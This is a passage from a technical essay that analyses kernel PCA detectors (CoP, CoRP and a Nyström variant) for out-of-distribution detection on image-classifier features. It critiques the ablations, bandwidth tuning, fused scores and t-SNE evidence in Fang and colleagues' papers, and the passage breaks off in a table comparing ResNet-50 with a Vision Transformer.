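and the matching kernel is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors. The training vectors from the earlier three-feature example show the effect. Plain PCA gave the new ID image (13, 4, 4) an error of 2 and the OOD image (5, 3, 1) an error of 1, so it ranked them the wrong way round. If one scales the six training vectors and both new vectors to length 1 and again keeps two directions, the errors become 0.013 for the ID image and 0.047 for the OOD image.

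CoP gives the same score to every vector along a ray from the origin, so the region it accepts is a cone. It would therefore fail on the two rings of Example 3.

CoRP adds the second ingredient, Euclidean distance between the scaled vectors. Fang and colleagues reasoned that if these distances help nearest neighbours to detect OOD inputs, then a kernel that depends on them should help PCA too. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the squared distance is 2 − 2c, and the Gaussian kernel becomes

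k = exp(−2γ(1 − c)).

CoRP therefore still compares only the directions of features, but it can model a curved arrangement of them. This is a plausible reason to try the kernel, but it isn't evidence that the features are arranged in a curve, because nearest neighbours would also work on features that form compact, linearly separable clusters.

The complete procedure has six steps.

1. Compute z for every ID training image and divide it by its length, giving a unit vector n.
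2. Choose a number M of random features. For each i from 1 to M, draw a vector ω_i whose entries are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2γ), and a number u_i uniformly between 0 and 2π. Save these draws, since every later input needs the same ones.
3. Map each n to Φ(z) = √(2/M) × [cos(ω_1 · n + u_1), …, cos(ω_M · n + u_M)].
4. Compute the mean μ_Φ and the M × M covariance matrix of the mapped training vectors. Take the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U_q.
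5. Map a new input in the same way and compute its reconstruction error, e_Φ(z) = ‖(I − U_q U_qᵀ)(Φ(z) − μ_Φ)‖.
6. Set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of held-out ID images, and flag any input with a larger error.

CoP skips steps 2 and 3 and uses n itself as Φ(z). Its covariance matrix therefore has as many rows as z has features.

### How random features imitate the kernel

The cosines in step 3 are called random Fourier features, a technique due to Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht. They work because the product of two mapped vectors is, on average, the Gaussian kernel. For a single random feature, write A = ω · a + u and B = ω · b + u. Then

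2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B).

The random shift u cancels in A − B. It appears twice in A + B, so the second cosine averages to zero. This leaves the average of cos(ω · (a − b)). Since ω · (a − b) is normal with mean 0 and variance 2γ‖a − b‖², this average equals exp(−γ‖a − b‖²).

With finitely many features, the match is approximate. At M = 4,096, the typical error in a kernel value is about 0.015, and halving that error takes four times as many features. The technique requires a kernel that depends only on a − b, such as the Gaussian kernel. The polynomial kernel, which Fang and colleagues also tried, needs a different approximation.

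Both papers by Fang and colleagues write the distribution of ω as N(0, √(2γ)I). The second entry normally stands for the covariance, but here √(2γ) has to be the standard deviation. Implementing it as a variance gives a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth √(γ/2) instead of γ.

### Avoiding the kernel matrix

Classical kernel PCA starts from a matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training points. For the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet-1K, this matrix has about 1.6 trillion entries and takes up 6.6 terabytes at four bytes per entry. *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA* (2026) notes that the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of training points and describes random features followed by standard PCA as the remedy for large datasets.

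With an explicit mapping, the only large matrix is the covariance matrix of the mapped features. For ResNet-50, it has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, which take up 64 MiB, and computing it takes one pass through the training images. Because the work of finding eigenvectors grows with the cube of the matrix's size, finding them for this matrix takes about 30 million times less work than for the full kernel matrix.

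As stated earlier, the reconstruction error equals the length of the projection onto the discarded directions, and the proof is short. Let v = Φ(z) − μ_Φ, and let U_p hold the discarded eigenvectors. The kept and discarded eigenvectors together form a complete set of perpendicular unit directions, so U_q U_qᵀ + U_p U_pᵀ = I. Subtracting the kept part of v leaves U_p U_pᵀ v, whose length is ‖U_pᵀ v‖. By Pythagoras's theorem,

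e_Φ(z)² = ‖U_pᵀ v‖² = ‖v‖² − ‖U_qᵀ v‖².

An implementation can store whichever of U_p and U_q is smaller.

Fang and colleagues use this identity to derive a version that works from the kernel matrix alone. They take the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix A and give the error as ‖Aᵀ k_z‖, where k_z is the vector of kernel values between z and the training points. This formula is wrong in general. For example, suppose the training vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the kernel is the ordinary dot product, and PCA keeps the first direction. The new vector (0, 3) has a reconstruction error of 3, but the formula gives 0 because the vector's dot product with both training vectors is 0.

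A correct version, for a kernel matrix that has been centred, subtracts the kept part from the whole:

e_Φ(z)² = k(z, z) − Σ (α_j · k_z)² / λ_j,

where the sum runs over the kept components, and α_j is the unit eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue λ_j. In the example this gives 9 − 0 = 9, and so an error of 3. CoP and CoRP don't use the faulty formula. It does undermine the comparison in which Fang and colleagues found detection from the kernel matrix to be worse than detection with explicit mappings, since the kernel-matrix side did not compute the reconstruction error.

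### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth γ has to suit the distances between the vectors. Guan and colleagues estimated that ResNet-50 features have an average squared length of several hundred, so two of them can easily be a squared distance of 100 apart. The table gives the kernel value for such a pair and for two pairs of unit-length vectors.

| γ | Unscaled, squared distance 100 | Unit length, cosine similarity 0.8 | Unit length, cosine similarity 0.2 |
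|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 10 | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 0.02 | 10⁻⁷ |

At γ = 1, two unscaled vectors at a distance of 10 have a similarity of almost zero. If all pairs are this far apart, the mapped vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, and PCA can't find any direction with more variation than the rest. After the vectors are scaled to unit length, the same γ gives different similarities for similar and dissimilar pairs.

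However, the unscaled pair in the first row has a usable kernel value of 0.37 with γ = 0.01. A suitable γ can therefore keep the Gaussian kernel from collapsing even without scaling to unit length, and anyone who tests that kernel on unscaled features has to choose a new γ. Scaling also stops the length of z from influencing the score.

When γ is very small, the Gaussian kernel adds little to the cosine kernel. For unit vectors, it is close to 1 − 2γ + 2γ(a · b). Centring removes the constant part, which leaves the cosine kernel multiplied by 2γ. The errors are therefore a scaled-down version of CoP's, and the ranking is almost the same.

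### The argument from feature lengths

In their longer 2025 paper, Fang and colleagues present the two mappings as responses to two nonlinear patterns in the features. They call the difference in length between ID and OOD vectors harmful and the distances between scaled vectors beneficial.

As with centring, the argument is that the difference in length between ID and OOD features separates their means and so distorts the projections. Fang and colleagues add that scaling the features to unit length brings the means closer together, which they illustrate with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and two scene datasets as OOD data.

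Scaling does help, probably because short vectors no longer get low errors just for being short. The smaller distance between the ID and OOD means is probably not the reason, since centring on the ID mean cannot lower the average squared error of OOD inputs. Dividing long vectors by their length also shrinks all distances, including the one between the means. To show that the means had really come closer, one would have to compare the distance between them with the spread of the features, before and after scaling.

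For the second pattern, Fang and colleagues use multidimensional scaling, which draws points on a page while trying to preserve the distances between them. In their plots, ID points lie closer together after scaling to unit length. They also cite the success of nearest-neighbour methods. Both observations suggest that distance is informative, which is a reason to use the Gaussian kernel, but neither observation shows whether a flat boundary would have been enough.

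### Landmarks instead of random features

The 2025 paper also adds a second way to approximate the Gaussian kernel, the Nyström method. Instead of drawing random directions, it selects M training images as landmarks and describes each input by its similarity to them. Let l_1, …, l_M be the landmarks' unit-length feature vectors and n the input's. The kernel matrix of the landmarks has eigenvectors Ũ and eigenvalues Λ̃, and the mapping is

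Φ(z) = Λ̃^(−1/2) Ũᵀ [k(n, l_1), …, k(n, l_M)].

Eigenvalues of zero, or very near it, have to be dropped first. PCA and the reconstruction error then follow as in CoRP.

The mapping reproduces the kernel exactly between landmarks and becomes less accurate further away from them. With a single landmark, it estimates the similarity of two inputs by multiplying their similarities to the landmark. If two identical inputs each have a similarity of 0.2 to the landmark, the estimate is 0.04, although their true similarity is 1.

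This inaccuracy can hurt detection. An input unlike every landmark maps to a point near zero, so its error depends almost entirely on the mean μ_Φ and may be small. Under the exact Gaussian kernel, the same input would map to a point of length 1 and have a large error. Random features approximately preserve this length. The risk to detection increases with γ. ResNet-50 features have no negative entries, so their cosine similarity is never below 0, and at γ = 1 their kernel value is never below about 0.14. At γ = 10 it can fall to about 10⁻⁹. This may partly explain why Fang and colleagues found the Nyström version far more sensitive to γ than random features.

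Fang and colleagues mainly change how the standard method selects landmarks. They compute the energy score of every training image from its class scores and take the 2,048 images with the lowest values. The network produces no large class score for these ID images. Fang and colleagues expect them to lie near the edge of the ID region, where randomly chosen landmarks would be scarce. They argue that filling the largest gap there lowers the highest error among ID inputs, so a stricter threshold can still accept those inputs.

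The paper states this as a proposition but does not prove it. The argument also fits a threshold that accepts all ID inputs better than it fits the usual threshold, which rejects the worst-scoring 5% of them. An image with low energy does not necessarily lie at the edge of the region, since the energy score depends on the last layer's weights as well as on z.

The detector identified OOD inputs clearly better with these low-energy landmarks than with random ones. However, the last layer now affects how the detector treats the features, so the improvement may come partly from information in the class scores. The version with random landmarks is therefore a better test of whether a nonlinear mapping of z is enough.

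### Settings and signs of failure

Besides γ, both versions require choosing q, the number of components to keep, and M, the number of random features or landmarks. Fang and colleagues chose q by the share of variation that the kept components explain. About 90% worked well for CoP. The Nyström version needed more than 99%, while CoRP on ImageNet-1K worked well with a lower share. For CoRP, they set M to four times the length of z on CIFAR-10 and twice its length on ImageNet-1K, which gives 4,096 for ResNet-50 and 2,560 for MobileNet.

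Most bad settings leave traces in ID data, so an operator can find them without OOD examples.

| Setting | If too small | If too large | What to check on ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth γ | The ranking becomes that of CoP | All inputs look unrelated | Kernel values of random pairs: all near 1, or all near 0 |
| Components q | Ordinary ID variation counts as error | Few directions remain in which an OOD input could stand out | Share of variation explained; errors on held-out images |
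| Random features M | The kernel is noisy | Computing takes longer | Whether a second random draw ranks held-out images differently |
| Landmarks M | Parts of the ID region are far from any landmark | Computing takes longer | Whether mapped held-out vectors are much shorter than 1 |

These checks exclude settings that cannot work, but they do not identify the best one. Fang and colleagues name the need to tune γ carefully as a limitation of their method. Neither paper reports the γ used for its main results or the data used to choose it. The curves that show how detection changes with γ use the benchmark's OOD sets, so choosing γ from them would mean tuning on the test data, and the detector would no longer be ID-only.

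### Cost compared with nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector compares each new image with stored training vectors, whereas kernel PCA needs only its mapping, the mean and the principal directions it keeps. Fang and colleagues measured both on the same machine with ResNet-50 and ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | Time per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, all 1,281,167 training vectors | 15.6 ms | nearly 20 GiB |
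| CoRP, 4,096 random features | 0.46 ms | 93 MiB |
| Nyström version, 2,048 landmarks | 0.21 ms | 83 MiB |

The 2024 paper reported even lower figures for CoRP, 0.09 ms and 29 MiB of storage. The 29 MiB covers the kept directions and the mean but not the random vectors ω_i, which take another 32 MiB at four bytes per number.

Kernel PCA's advantage over nearest neighbours is smaller than it appears in the table. Storing 1,281,167 vectors of 2,048 numbers takes 20 GiB at eight bytes per number, but half that at the usual four. More importantly, the nearest-neighbour detector doesn't need all the vectors. With a random 1% of them and k reduced from 1,000 to 10, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 54.3% on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, against 54.7% with the full set. That 1% fits into about 100 MiB, nearly as little as kernel PCA uses.

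The difference in time also shrinks with sampling. Sun and colleagues measured 10.31 ms per image with the full search and 7.04 ms with the 1% sample, evidently including the time to run the network. Using only the highest softmax probability also took 7.04 ms, so the sampled search added no measurable delay. Computational savings are therefore a good reason to prefer kernel PCA to a full search, but a weak reason to prefer it to a sampled search.

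### Other nonlinear detectors on frozen features

Nearest-neighbour distance can rank an OOD point as more familiar than an ID point. Suppose the ID data lie on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral with empty space between its layers. The training points form a square grid on the sheet with a spacing of 1, and neighbouring layers are 2 apart. A new ID point in the middle of a grid square is 0.71 from the nearest training point. An OOD point 0.5 above a training point, in the gap between layers, is closer. PCA does no better, because the roll extends in all three dimensions and no plane fits it.

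*Characterizing Submanifold Region for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which Fang and colleagues cite for the Swiss-roll case, proposes the tangent distance. This method fits small flat patches to neighbouring ID features and measures the distance from a new input to the nearest patch. In the example, the ID point lies on its patch, so its distance is 0, while the OOD point's distance is 0.5. Together, the linear fits produce a curved boundary. The method needs enough training points to find the patches, and if the layers were closer together than the grid points, a patch might join two layers.

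High dimension is another problem for distances. If two vectors had 2,048 independent, normally distributed features, their squared distance would typically vary by only about 3% from pair to pair, so near and far neighbours would hardly differ in distance. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li) proposes searching for neighbours in a subspace of the features. The method changes the network's training, so it does not show what a detector could achieve on the features of an existing network. *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (Datta, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for topological features of a network's internal vectors that characterise OOD inputs.

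A mapping can also be learned instead of chosen by hand. Fang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on ResNet-50 features, with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset:

- **Selecting random features.** A method by Aman Sinha and John Duchi weights the random features so that images of the same class become more similar. It reduced the 4,096 features to 1,961 and lowered the average FPR95 from 48.6% to 46.6%.
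- **Learning the Gaussian kernel.** A Gaussian process, a probabilistic model built on a kernel, learned the kernel's parameters by predicting the ID classes. FPR95 fell to 42.4% with 2,048 random features, and from 38.2% to 32.3% with the Nyström version.
- **Training an autoencoder.** A small neural network learned to compress z and restore it, and its reconstruction error served as the score. Its FPR95 was 60.2%, well below plain PCA's 84.4% but above that of either kernel version.

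The second result is the most useful for judging the method. The form of the kernel stayed the same, so the 5.8-point gain with the Nyström version came from better parameters, learned from ID labels alone. The hand-tuned values were evidently not the best available, so the result of comparing two kernels could depend on how well each was tuned.

Fang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder did worse because it is trained to reconstruct its input accurately, not to separate ID from OOD inputs. But PCA also minimises reconstruction error in z, and kernel PCA does so after a fixed mapping, so the training objective alone does not explain the difference. The autoencoder is nonlinear too, so the choice of mapping evidently matters much more than whether the mapping is nonlinear.

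*SLE-FNO* (2026) uses the same sequence of scaling, random features and PCA to detect shifted data for Fourier neural operators, which are networks that learn to solve physical equations. It also repeats the original diagnosis that standard PCA struggles with nonlinear shifts because it is linear.

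## Checking whether nonlinearity produced the gain

CoRP detects OOD inputs far better than plain PCA does, and Fang and colleagues take this as evidence about the shape of the features. In their conference slides, they write "Better performance, indicating superior non-linearity". But CoRP adds both scaling to unit length and a Gaussian kernel to plain PCA, and the Nyström version also involves a choice of landmarks. Each could improve detection for its own reason. Both papers include experiments that add or swap these components one at a time, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K with the ordinary classification loss.

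### One ingredient at a time

The table gives averages over the four OOD sets, in per cent.

| Detector | Unit length | Kernel | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PCA | no | none | 84.41 | 57.46 |
| CoP | yes | none beyond the scaling | 58.40 | 83.86 |
| CoRP | yes | Gaussian, random features | 48.60 | 87.53 |
| Nyström, uniform landmarks | yes | Gaussian | 49.94 | 87.17 |
| Nyström, high-energy landmarks | yes | Gaussian | 58.23 | 83.79 |
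| Nyström, low-energy landmarks | yes | Gaussian | 38.15 | 91.02 |

Scaling to unit length lowers FPR95 by 26.0 points, and the Gaussian kernel with random features lowers it by another 9.8. Scaling therefore accounts for 73% of CoRP's FPR95 gain over plain PCA and 88% of its AUROC gain.

In the Nyström rows, the gain depends on how the landmarks are chosen. With landmarks drawn uniformly from the training images, the Gaussian kernel improves on CoP by 8.5 points. This is close to the gain with random features, as expected, since both methods approximate the same kernel. When the landmarks are the training images with the largest energy scores, the gain disappears, and FPR95 is within 0.4 points of CoP's on every OOD set.

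Low-energy landmarks improve on uniform ones by a further 11.8 points, some of which may come from the class scores used to compute the energy score. Fang and colleagues also used this information when they multiplied the energy score by a factor based on CoRP's error, and FPR95 fell to 32.65%, lower than with low-energy landmarks. A fairer test of landmarks near the edge of the ID region would pick them from z alone, for example by choosing the images furthest from their nearest neighbours.

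In another ablation, Fang and colleagues ran CoRP on the outputs of ResNet-50's earlier blocks. One block before the end, its FPR95 was 72.38%, compared with 48.60% on z. Moving to the last block thus lowered FPR95 by about 24 points, more than twice the 10-point improvement from using the Gaussian kernel on scaled features.

### The Gaussian kernel without scaling

How much of the gain is attributed to the scaling and how much to the Gaussian kernel also depends on which is added first. Without the scaling, the Gaussian kernel has an FPR95 of 94.88% and an AUROC of 50.60%, which is worse than plain PCA. Fang and colleagues conclude that the cosine kernel, their name for the scaling, is essential.

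The Gaussian kernel's poor results on unscaled features seem to come from a badly chosen bandwidth. On all four OOD sets, FPR95 is between 94.4% and 95.2% and AUROC is between 50.3% and 50.9%, about the same as random guessing. Plain PCA reaches an AUROC of 87.77% on Textures, and a Gaussian kernel with a small γ should rank inputs almost as plain PCA does, so a well-tuned one should keep most of that performance. A γ that suits unit-length vectors would cause this failure, because it makes the kernel values of unscaled features almost zero. The Laplacian kernel, which uses the sum of absolute differences instead of squared distance, fails in the same way, with an AUROC of 50.17%.

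Neither paper gives γ for any of these rows or mentions choosing a new value for the unscaled features. They also omit the number of components kept in plain PCA, although Fang and colleagues show that this number affects both CoP and CoRP.

In the longer paper, the row for the Gaussian kernel on unscaled features with the Nyström method cannot be correct, so it can't serve as a second test. It has an FPR95 of 38.15%, the same as the low-energy version with scaling, and an AUROC of 35.44%. At that FPR95, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs rejects 61.85% of OOD inputs. Every accepted ID input scores higher than every rejected OOD input, so the AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 61.85%, or 58.8%.

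The other kernels are hard to rank for a different reason. The table gives FPR95 for kernels applied after scaling, in per cent.

| Kernel after scaling | Random approximation | Nyström |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 68.01 | 58.42 |
| Laplacian | 62.54 | 54.05 |
| Gaussian | 48.60 | 38.15 |

Fang and colleagues' claim that the polynomial and Laplacian kernels bring no gain over CoP and hurt separability holds only for the random approximations. With the Nyström method, the polynomial kernel nearly matches CoP's 58.40% and the Laplacian kernel beats it by 4.4 points. The Gaussian entry in the Nyström column uses low-energy landmarks, so the other two probably do as well, and some of their improvement may come from the class scores. Changing the approximation moves each result by 8 to 10 points, about as much as the Gaussian kernel adds to CoP. A poor result for one of these kernels may therefore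 be due to its approximation rather than the features.

Neither paper gives error bars for these results. Fang and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper's checklist that the networks are pre-trained and that PCA is deterministic. Plain PCA and CoP are deterministic, but CoRP depends on a random draw of thousands of vectors, and uniform landmarks are random too. The 9.8-point gain is probably too large to be an accident of one draw, but the 1.3-point difference between random features and uniform landmarks could easily be due to chance.

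### Whether scaling counts as nonlinearity

Nonlinearity produced the whole gain if unit-length scaling counts as nonlinear, and at most about a quarter of CoRP's gain otherwise.

Scaling z to unit length is formally a nonlinear operation. Doubling z leaves z/‖z‖ unchanged, whereas a linear function's output would double. The scaling is the exact feature mapping of the cosine kernel, so CoP is a case of kernel PCA. Fang and colleagues also count the difference in length itself as a nonlinear pattern.

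Scaling can also make inseparable groups linearly separable. Suppose ID points lie in the plane at 45° from the x-axis, at every distance between 1 and 10 from the origin, and OOD points lie at 20° and 70° over the same distances. An ID point at distance 5 is the midpoint of two OOD points, so no straight line can separate the groups. After scaling, all points at the same angle move to a single point on the unit circle, and the line x + y = 1.35 separates the groups.

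But plain PCA separates ID from OOD points in this example. It keeps the 45° line, so ID points have zero reconstruction error and all OOD points have a positive error. Such an arrangement would explain why a hyperplane fails on unscaled features, but not why PCA fails.

Scaling a feature vector z to unit length also never moves it across a hyperplane through the origin, because w · z and w · (z/‖z‖) always have the same sign. So if such a hyperplane separates two groups after scaling, it already separated them before.

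Guan and colleagues obtained a similar correction without a kernel by dividing the PCA error by the length of z. With n = z/‖z‖, the two scores are

- norm-divided PCA: r(z) = ‖P(n − μ/‖z‖)‖, and
- CoP: e(z) = ‖P′(n − μ′)‖,

where μ′ is the mean of the scaled training vectors and P′ removes the directions that PCA keeps after scaling. If both versions kept the same directions, and those included the direction of the mean, both scores would equal ‖Pn‖. One description of this operation is a nonlinear mapping followed by PCA, and another is linear PCA with a correction for length.

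Müller and Hein (2025) give a third description in *Mahalanobis++*. They scale features to unit length before computing the Mahalanobis distance, and treat this step as normalisation. They say that large variations in feature length violate the assumption that features are normally distributed, and that scaling mitigates the problem.

It is more useful to distinguish removing an unhelpful difference in length from straightening a curved boundary. The difference in length already explains why plain PCA fails and why scaling helps, and no ablation shows that a curved boundary is needed to explain the 26-point gain. Curvature is more likely to explain the Gaussian kernel's 10-point gain, though CoRP also has an extra setting to tune.

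Comparing norm-divided PCA alone with CoP alone would test how much the kernel description adds, but Guan and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both report results for norm-divided PCA only in combination with other scores.

### What the averages conceal

The energy score requires no PCA, kernel or stored training features. Its average FPR95 is 58.41%, almost the same as CoP's 58.40%, but the two detectors behave very differently. The table gives FPR95 in per cent and includes nearest neighbours as a second detector that uses unit-length features.

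| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average without Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 60.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.0 | 68.8 | 76.3 | 11.8 | 54.0 | 68.0 |
| CoP | 67.3 | 75.5 | 82.5 | 8.3 | 58.4 | 75.1 |
| CoRP | 50.1 | 62.6 | 72.8 | 9.0 | 48.6 | 61.8 |
| Nyström, uniform | 52.3 | 61.5 | 73.6 | 12.4 | 49.9 | 62.5 |
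| Nyström, low-energy | 38.6 | 43.5 | 57.4 | 13.2 | 38.2 | 46.5 |

CoP is 12 to 18 points worse than the energy score on plants and on both sets of scenes, but 45 points better on Textures. CoRP's lead of almost 10 points over the energy score also comes from Textures, and without that set CoRP is slightly worse. In AUROC, CoRP trails the energy score on all three other sets, by 0.6 to 4 points.

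The two components of CoRP, scaling and the Gaussian kernel, also help most on different datasets. Scaling helps most on Textures, where it lowers FPR95 by 38 points. The Gaussian kernel lowers FPR95 by 17 points on iNaturalist, 13 on SUN and 10 on Places, but raises it by 0.7 points on Textures. Its average gain of 9.8 points is therefore representative only of Places.

Textures is a poor dataset for supporting claims about unfamiliar classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ImageNet-1K object in about a quarter of the Textures images they checked. If that proportion holds across the whole set, CoP must reject at least two thirds of the images that contain a familiar object, because it accepts only 8.3% of the set. CoP probably responds to how close-up photographs of surfaces differ from ordinary photographs, and much less to which objects an image contains.

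An average can also hide an error. In the longer paper's comparison of detectors that clip features, one competing method has an FPR95 of 0.00% and an AUROC of 100.00% on Places, but 45.34% and 90.52% on SUN, which contains similar scenes. The Places entry is almost certainly a mistake, and including it lowers that method's average FPR95 from 30.7% to 23.0%.

Fang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and five OOD sets for CIFAR-10. Every detector's average FPR95 in the table is 12 to 23 points lower on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-1K.

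| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 38.02 | 93.05 |
| Nearest neighbours | 30.77 | 94.15 |
| CoP | 37.78 | 91.20 |
| CoRP | 27.34 | 94.95 |
| Nyström, low-energy | 25.73 | 95.25 |

Neither paper's CIFAR-10 table has a row for plain PCA, so we can't calculate what scaling contributed. The Gaussian kernel lowers average FPR95 by 10.4 points compared with CoP, close to its 9.8 points on ImageNet-1K, but the effect again varies widely between datasets. FPR95 falls by 32 points on iSUN and by 20 on Places365, and it rises by 9 on house numbers. Low-energy landmarks add only 1.6 points to CoRP's result on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.5 on ImageNet-1K.

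On both datasets, CoP is 4 to 7 points worse than nearest neighbours, and CoRP is 3 to 5 points better. Kernel PCA's advantage over nearest neighbours, an earlier detector that also uses scaled features, is much smaller than CoRP's 36-point advantage over plain PCA.

### What fusion hides

The lowest error rates in both papers come from fused scores. Fang and colleagues follow the recipe of Guan and colleagues, with their own error in place of r and S for the other score:

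fused score = (1 − error) × S.

The table gives average FPR95 on ResNet-50 for four choices of S. MSP is the highest softmax probability. BATS, like ReAct, clips unusual feature values.

| Score S | S alone | With norm-divided PCA | With CoP | With CoRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.95 | 62.71 | 62.28 | 54.46 |
| Energy | 58.41 | 49.50 | 47.02 | 32.65 |
| BATS | 44.01 | 33.23 | 30.29 | 24.41 |
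| ReAct | 31.43 | 18.66 | 19.73 | 17.68 |

CoP and norm-divided PCA differ by at most 3 points in every row, as I would expect if both mainly correct for length. With ReAct, norm-divided PCA, which uses no kernel, is ahead.

CoRP has the lowest FPR95 in every row, but its lead over norm-divided PCA ranges from 17 points with the energy score to 1 point with ReAct. The lead with ReAct comes entirely from Textures, where CoRP has 12.57% and norm-divided PCA 18.67%; norm-divided PCA is slightly better on the other three sets. With low-energy landmarks, the Nyström version combined with ReAct reaches an FPR95 of 15.26% and an AUROC of 96.79%, the best average among the methods that Fang and colleagues compare on this network. That detector uses class scores twice, once to choose landmarks and once in S.

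Fusion makes it hard to trace a gain to the shape of the features because the result depends on the scale of the errors as well as their order. Suppose an ID image has an energy score of 15 and an error of 0.1, and an OOD image has an energy score of 16 and an error of 0.15. The fused scores are 13.5 and 13.6, so the OOD image wrongly ranks as more familiar. Multiplying both errors by 4 leaves their order unchanged, but the fused scores become 9.0 and 6.4, which is the right order. A kernel that only scaled up the errors could therefore improve the fused score without separating ID from OOD features any better.

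Multiplying by the energy score S also restores information about feature length that scaling removes, because longer feature vectors tend to produce larger class scores. This is another reason the fused results cannot show what the unit-length features contain by themselves.

### The t-SNE plots

Both papers open with two t-SNE plots, one of the original features and one of the mapped features, and present the first as showing linear inseparability. The 2024 paper adds plots for the Gaussian kernel alone, which Fang and colleagues call a complete mess, and for the cosine kernel alone, where the groups look more distinct.

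t-SNE arranges points by their neighbours and never looks for a separating hyperplane. Suppose ID inputs have 2,048 independent features with standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 6 in one of them. A hyperplane across the shift has an AUROC above 99.99%. The squared distance between two ID points averages 4,096, and between an ID and an OOD point it averages 4,132. This difference of 36 is small compared with the random variation between pairs, whose standard deviation is 128. Neighbours therefore say little about which group a point belongs to, and the plot could easily mix two groups that a hyperplane separates almost perfectly.

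*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that t-SNE has related failures. Readers cannot always infer from the plot how strongly the data are clustered. In one example, t-SNE draws two clear clusters from points that are nearly all the same distance apart. In another, it draws a shapeless blob from two easily separated clusters plus a single point placed to disrupt the plot.

The results on outliers matter even more for OOD detection. The same paper proves that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, whatever the data. In its experiments, t-SNE often placed distant outliers inside the clusters formed by the rest of the data. OOD points that appear among ID points in a t-SNE plot may therefore be far from them in the feature space.

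The groups look more distinct after scaling, but this is equally weak evidence. Scaling changes the distances t-SNE takes as input, so the plot would change even if the best hyperplane separated the groups equally well before and after. The histograms of reconstruction errors beside the plots are more informative because they show that the kernel detector ranks inputs better, though they do not show why.

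### A minimal set of controls

A labelled linear probe on the original features would test the diagnosis directly, but neither paper includes one. On iNaturalist, CoRP reaches an AUROC of 89.3%, while the linear probe that Long and colleagues trained on another ResNet-50 reaches 99.8%. Even with the kernel mapping, CoRP is about 10 points below what a linear boundary in the original feature space can achieve.

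Anyone who claims that a nonlinear mapping improved detection because the features were linearly inseparable should run at least the following controls.

1. **Two labelled probes on z.** Train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same split, with equal care in tuning. The diagnosis requires the linear probe to do poorly and the nonlinear one to do clearly better.
2. **Length corrections without a further kernel.** Report plain PCA, norm-divided PCA and PCA on unit-length features, each on its own. Only a gain beyond the best of these can count as evidence for a curved arrangement.
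3. **A new bandwidth for every version.** Choose γ and the number of components by the same rule for each kernel, with and without scaling, and state the rule and the values. The test OOD sets must play no part in the choice. *DAVIS* is an example of a recent method tuned without any OOD validation data.
4. **Repeated random draws.** Run each random approximation several times and report the spread. If two approximations of one kernel disagree by more than that, the comparison between kernels is not yet reliable.
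5. **The same information for every detector.** Use landmarks chosen without class scores, or let the linear detector use class scores too.
6. **Results for each OOD set, before fusion.** Include a near-OOD set without ID objects, such as NINCO, and check whether the gain survives when Textures is left out.

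## Repeating the test across architectures and training methods

Most of the kernel PCA results so far come from one network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K with the ordinary classification loss. Other networks may arrange their features differently, so PCA may not fail on them and a kernel may not help. Published comparisons are hard to interpret because the networks usually differ in several ways at once. For example, the Vision Transformer that Fang and colleagues tested differs from their ResNet-50 in architecture, pretraining data and image size (384 × 384 pixels instead of 224 × 224).

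### Changing one thing at a time

A fair comparison uses the same OOD images, layer and tuning effort for every network. It changes only one property of the network, such as its architecture, pretraining data or loss.

The same OOD images can be more familiar to some networks than to others. ImageNet-21K, a dataset of about 21,000 classes often used for pretraining, contains many plants. A network pretrained on it has already learned to tell plants apart, even if its final classes come from ImageNet-1K. That may make iNaturalist easier for it, whatever its architecture.

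The number of dimensions in z also differs between networks. By Cover's count, a hyperplane can separate half of all labellings of 1,538 images using ViT-B/16 features, 2,562 using MobileNet features and 4,098 using ResNet-50 features. A linear probe trained on 2,000 labelled images could therefore fit almost any random labelling with MobileNet or ResNet-50 features, but almost none with ViT-B/16 features. Each probe needs its own penalty strength and enough images for the largest z in the comparison.

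Kernel detectors need to be tuned for each network as well as each kernel. For example, ResNet-50 features are never negative but ViT features can be, so their cosine similarities have different ranges.

Networks with the same architecture can also differ in feature geometry. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compared 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each released with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always classify ImageNet more accurately. But when the older weights gave the classes a higher effective dimension and a higher "utility", a related measure of how easily a linear classifier separates them, they also transferred better to unseen classes. The experiment measured how well a network can learn new classes and didn't test how well a detector rejects them. It still shows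 that a result for one set of ResNet-50 or MobileNet weights may not hold for another.

### Kernel PCA on a Vision Transformer

Fang and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The table compares it with their standard ResNet-50 on the same four OOD sets. Each cell gives average FPR95 and AUROC in per cent.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
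| Mahalanobis | 87.43 / 55.47 | 43.21 / 90.69 |
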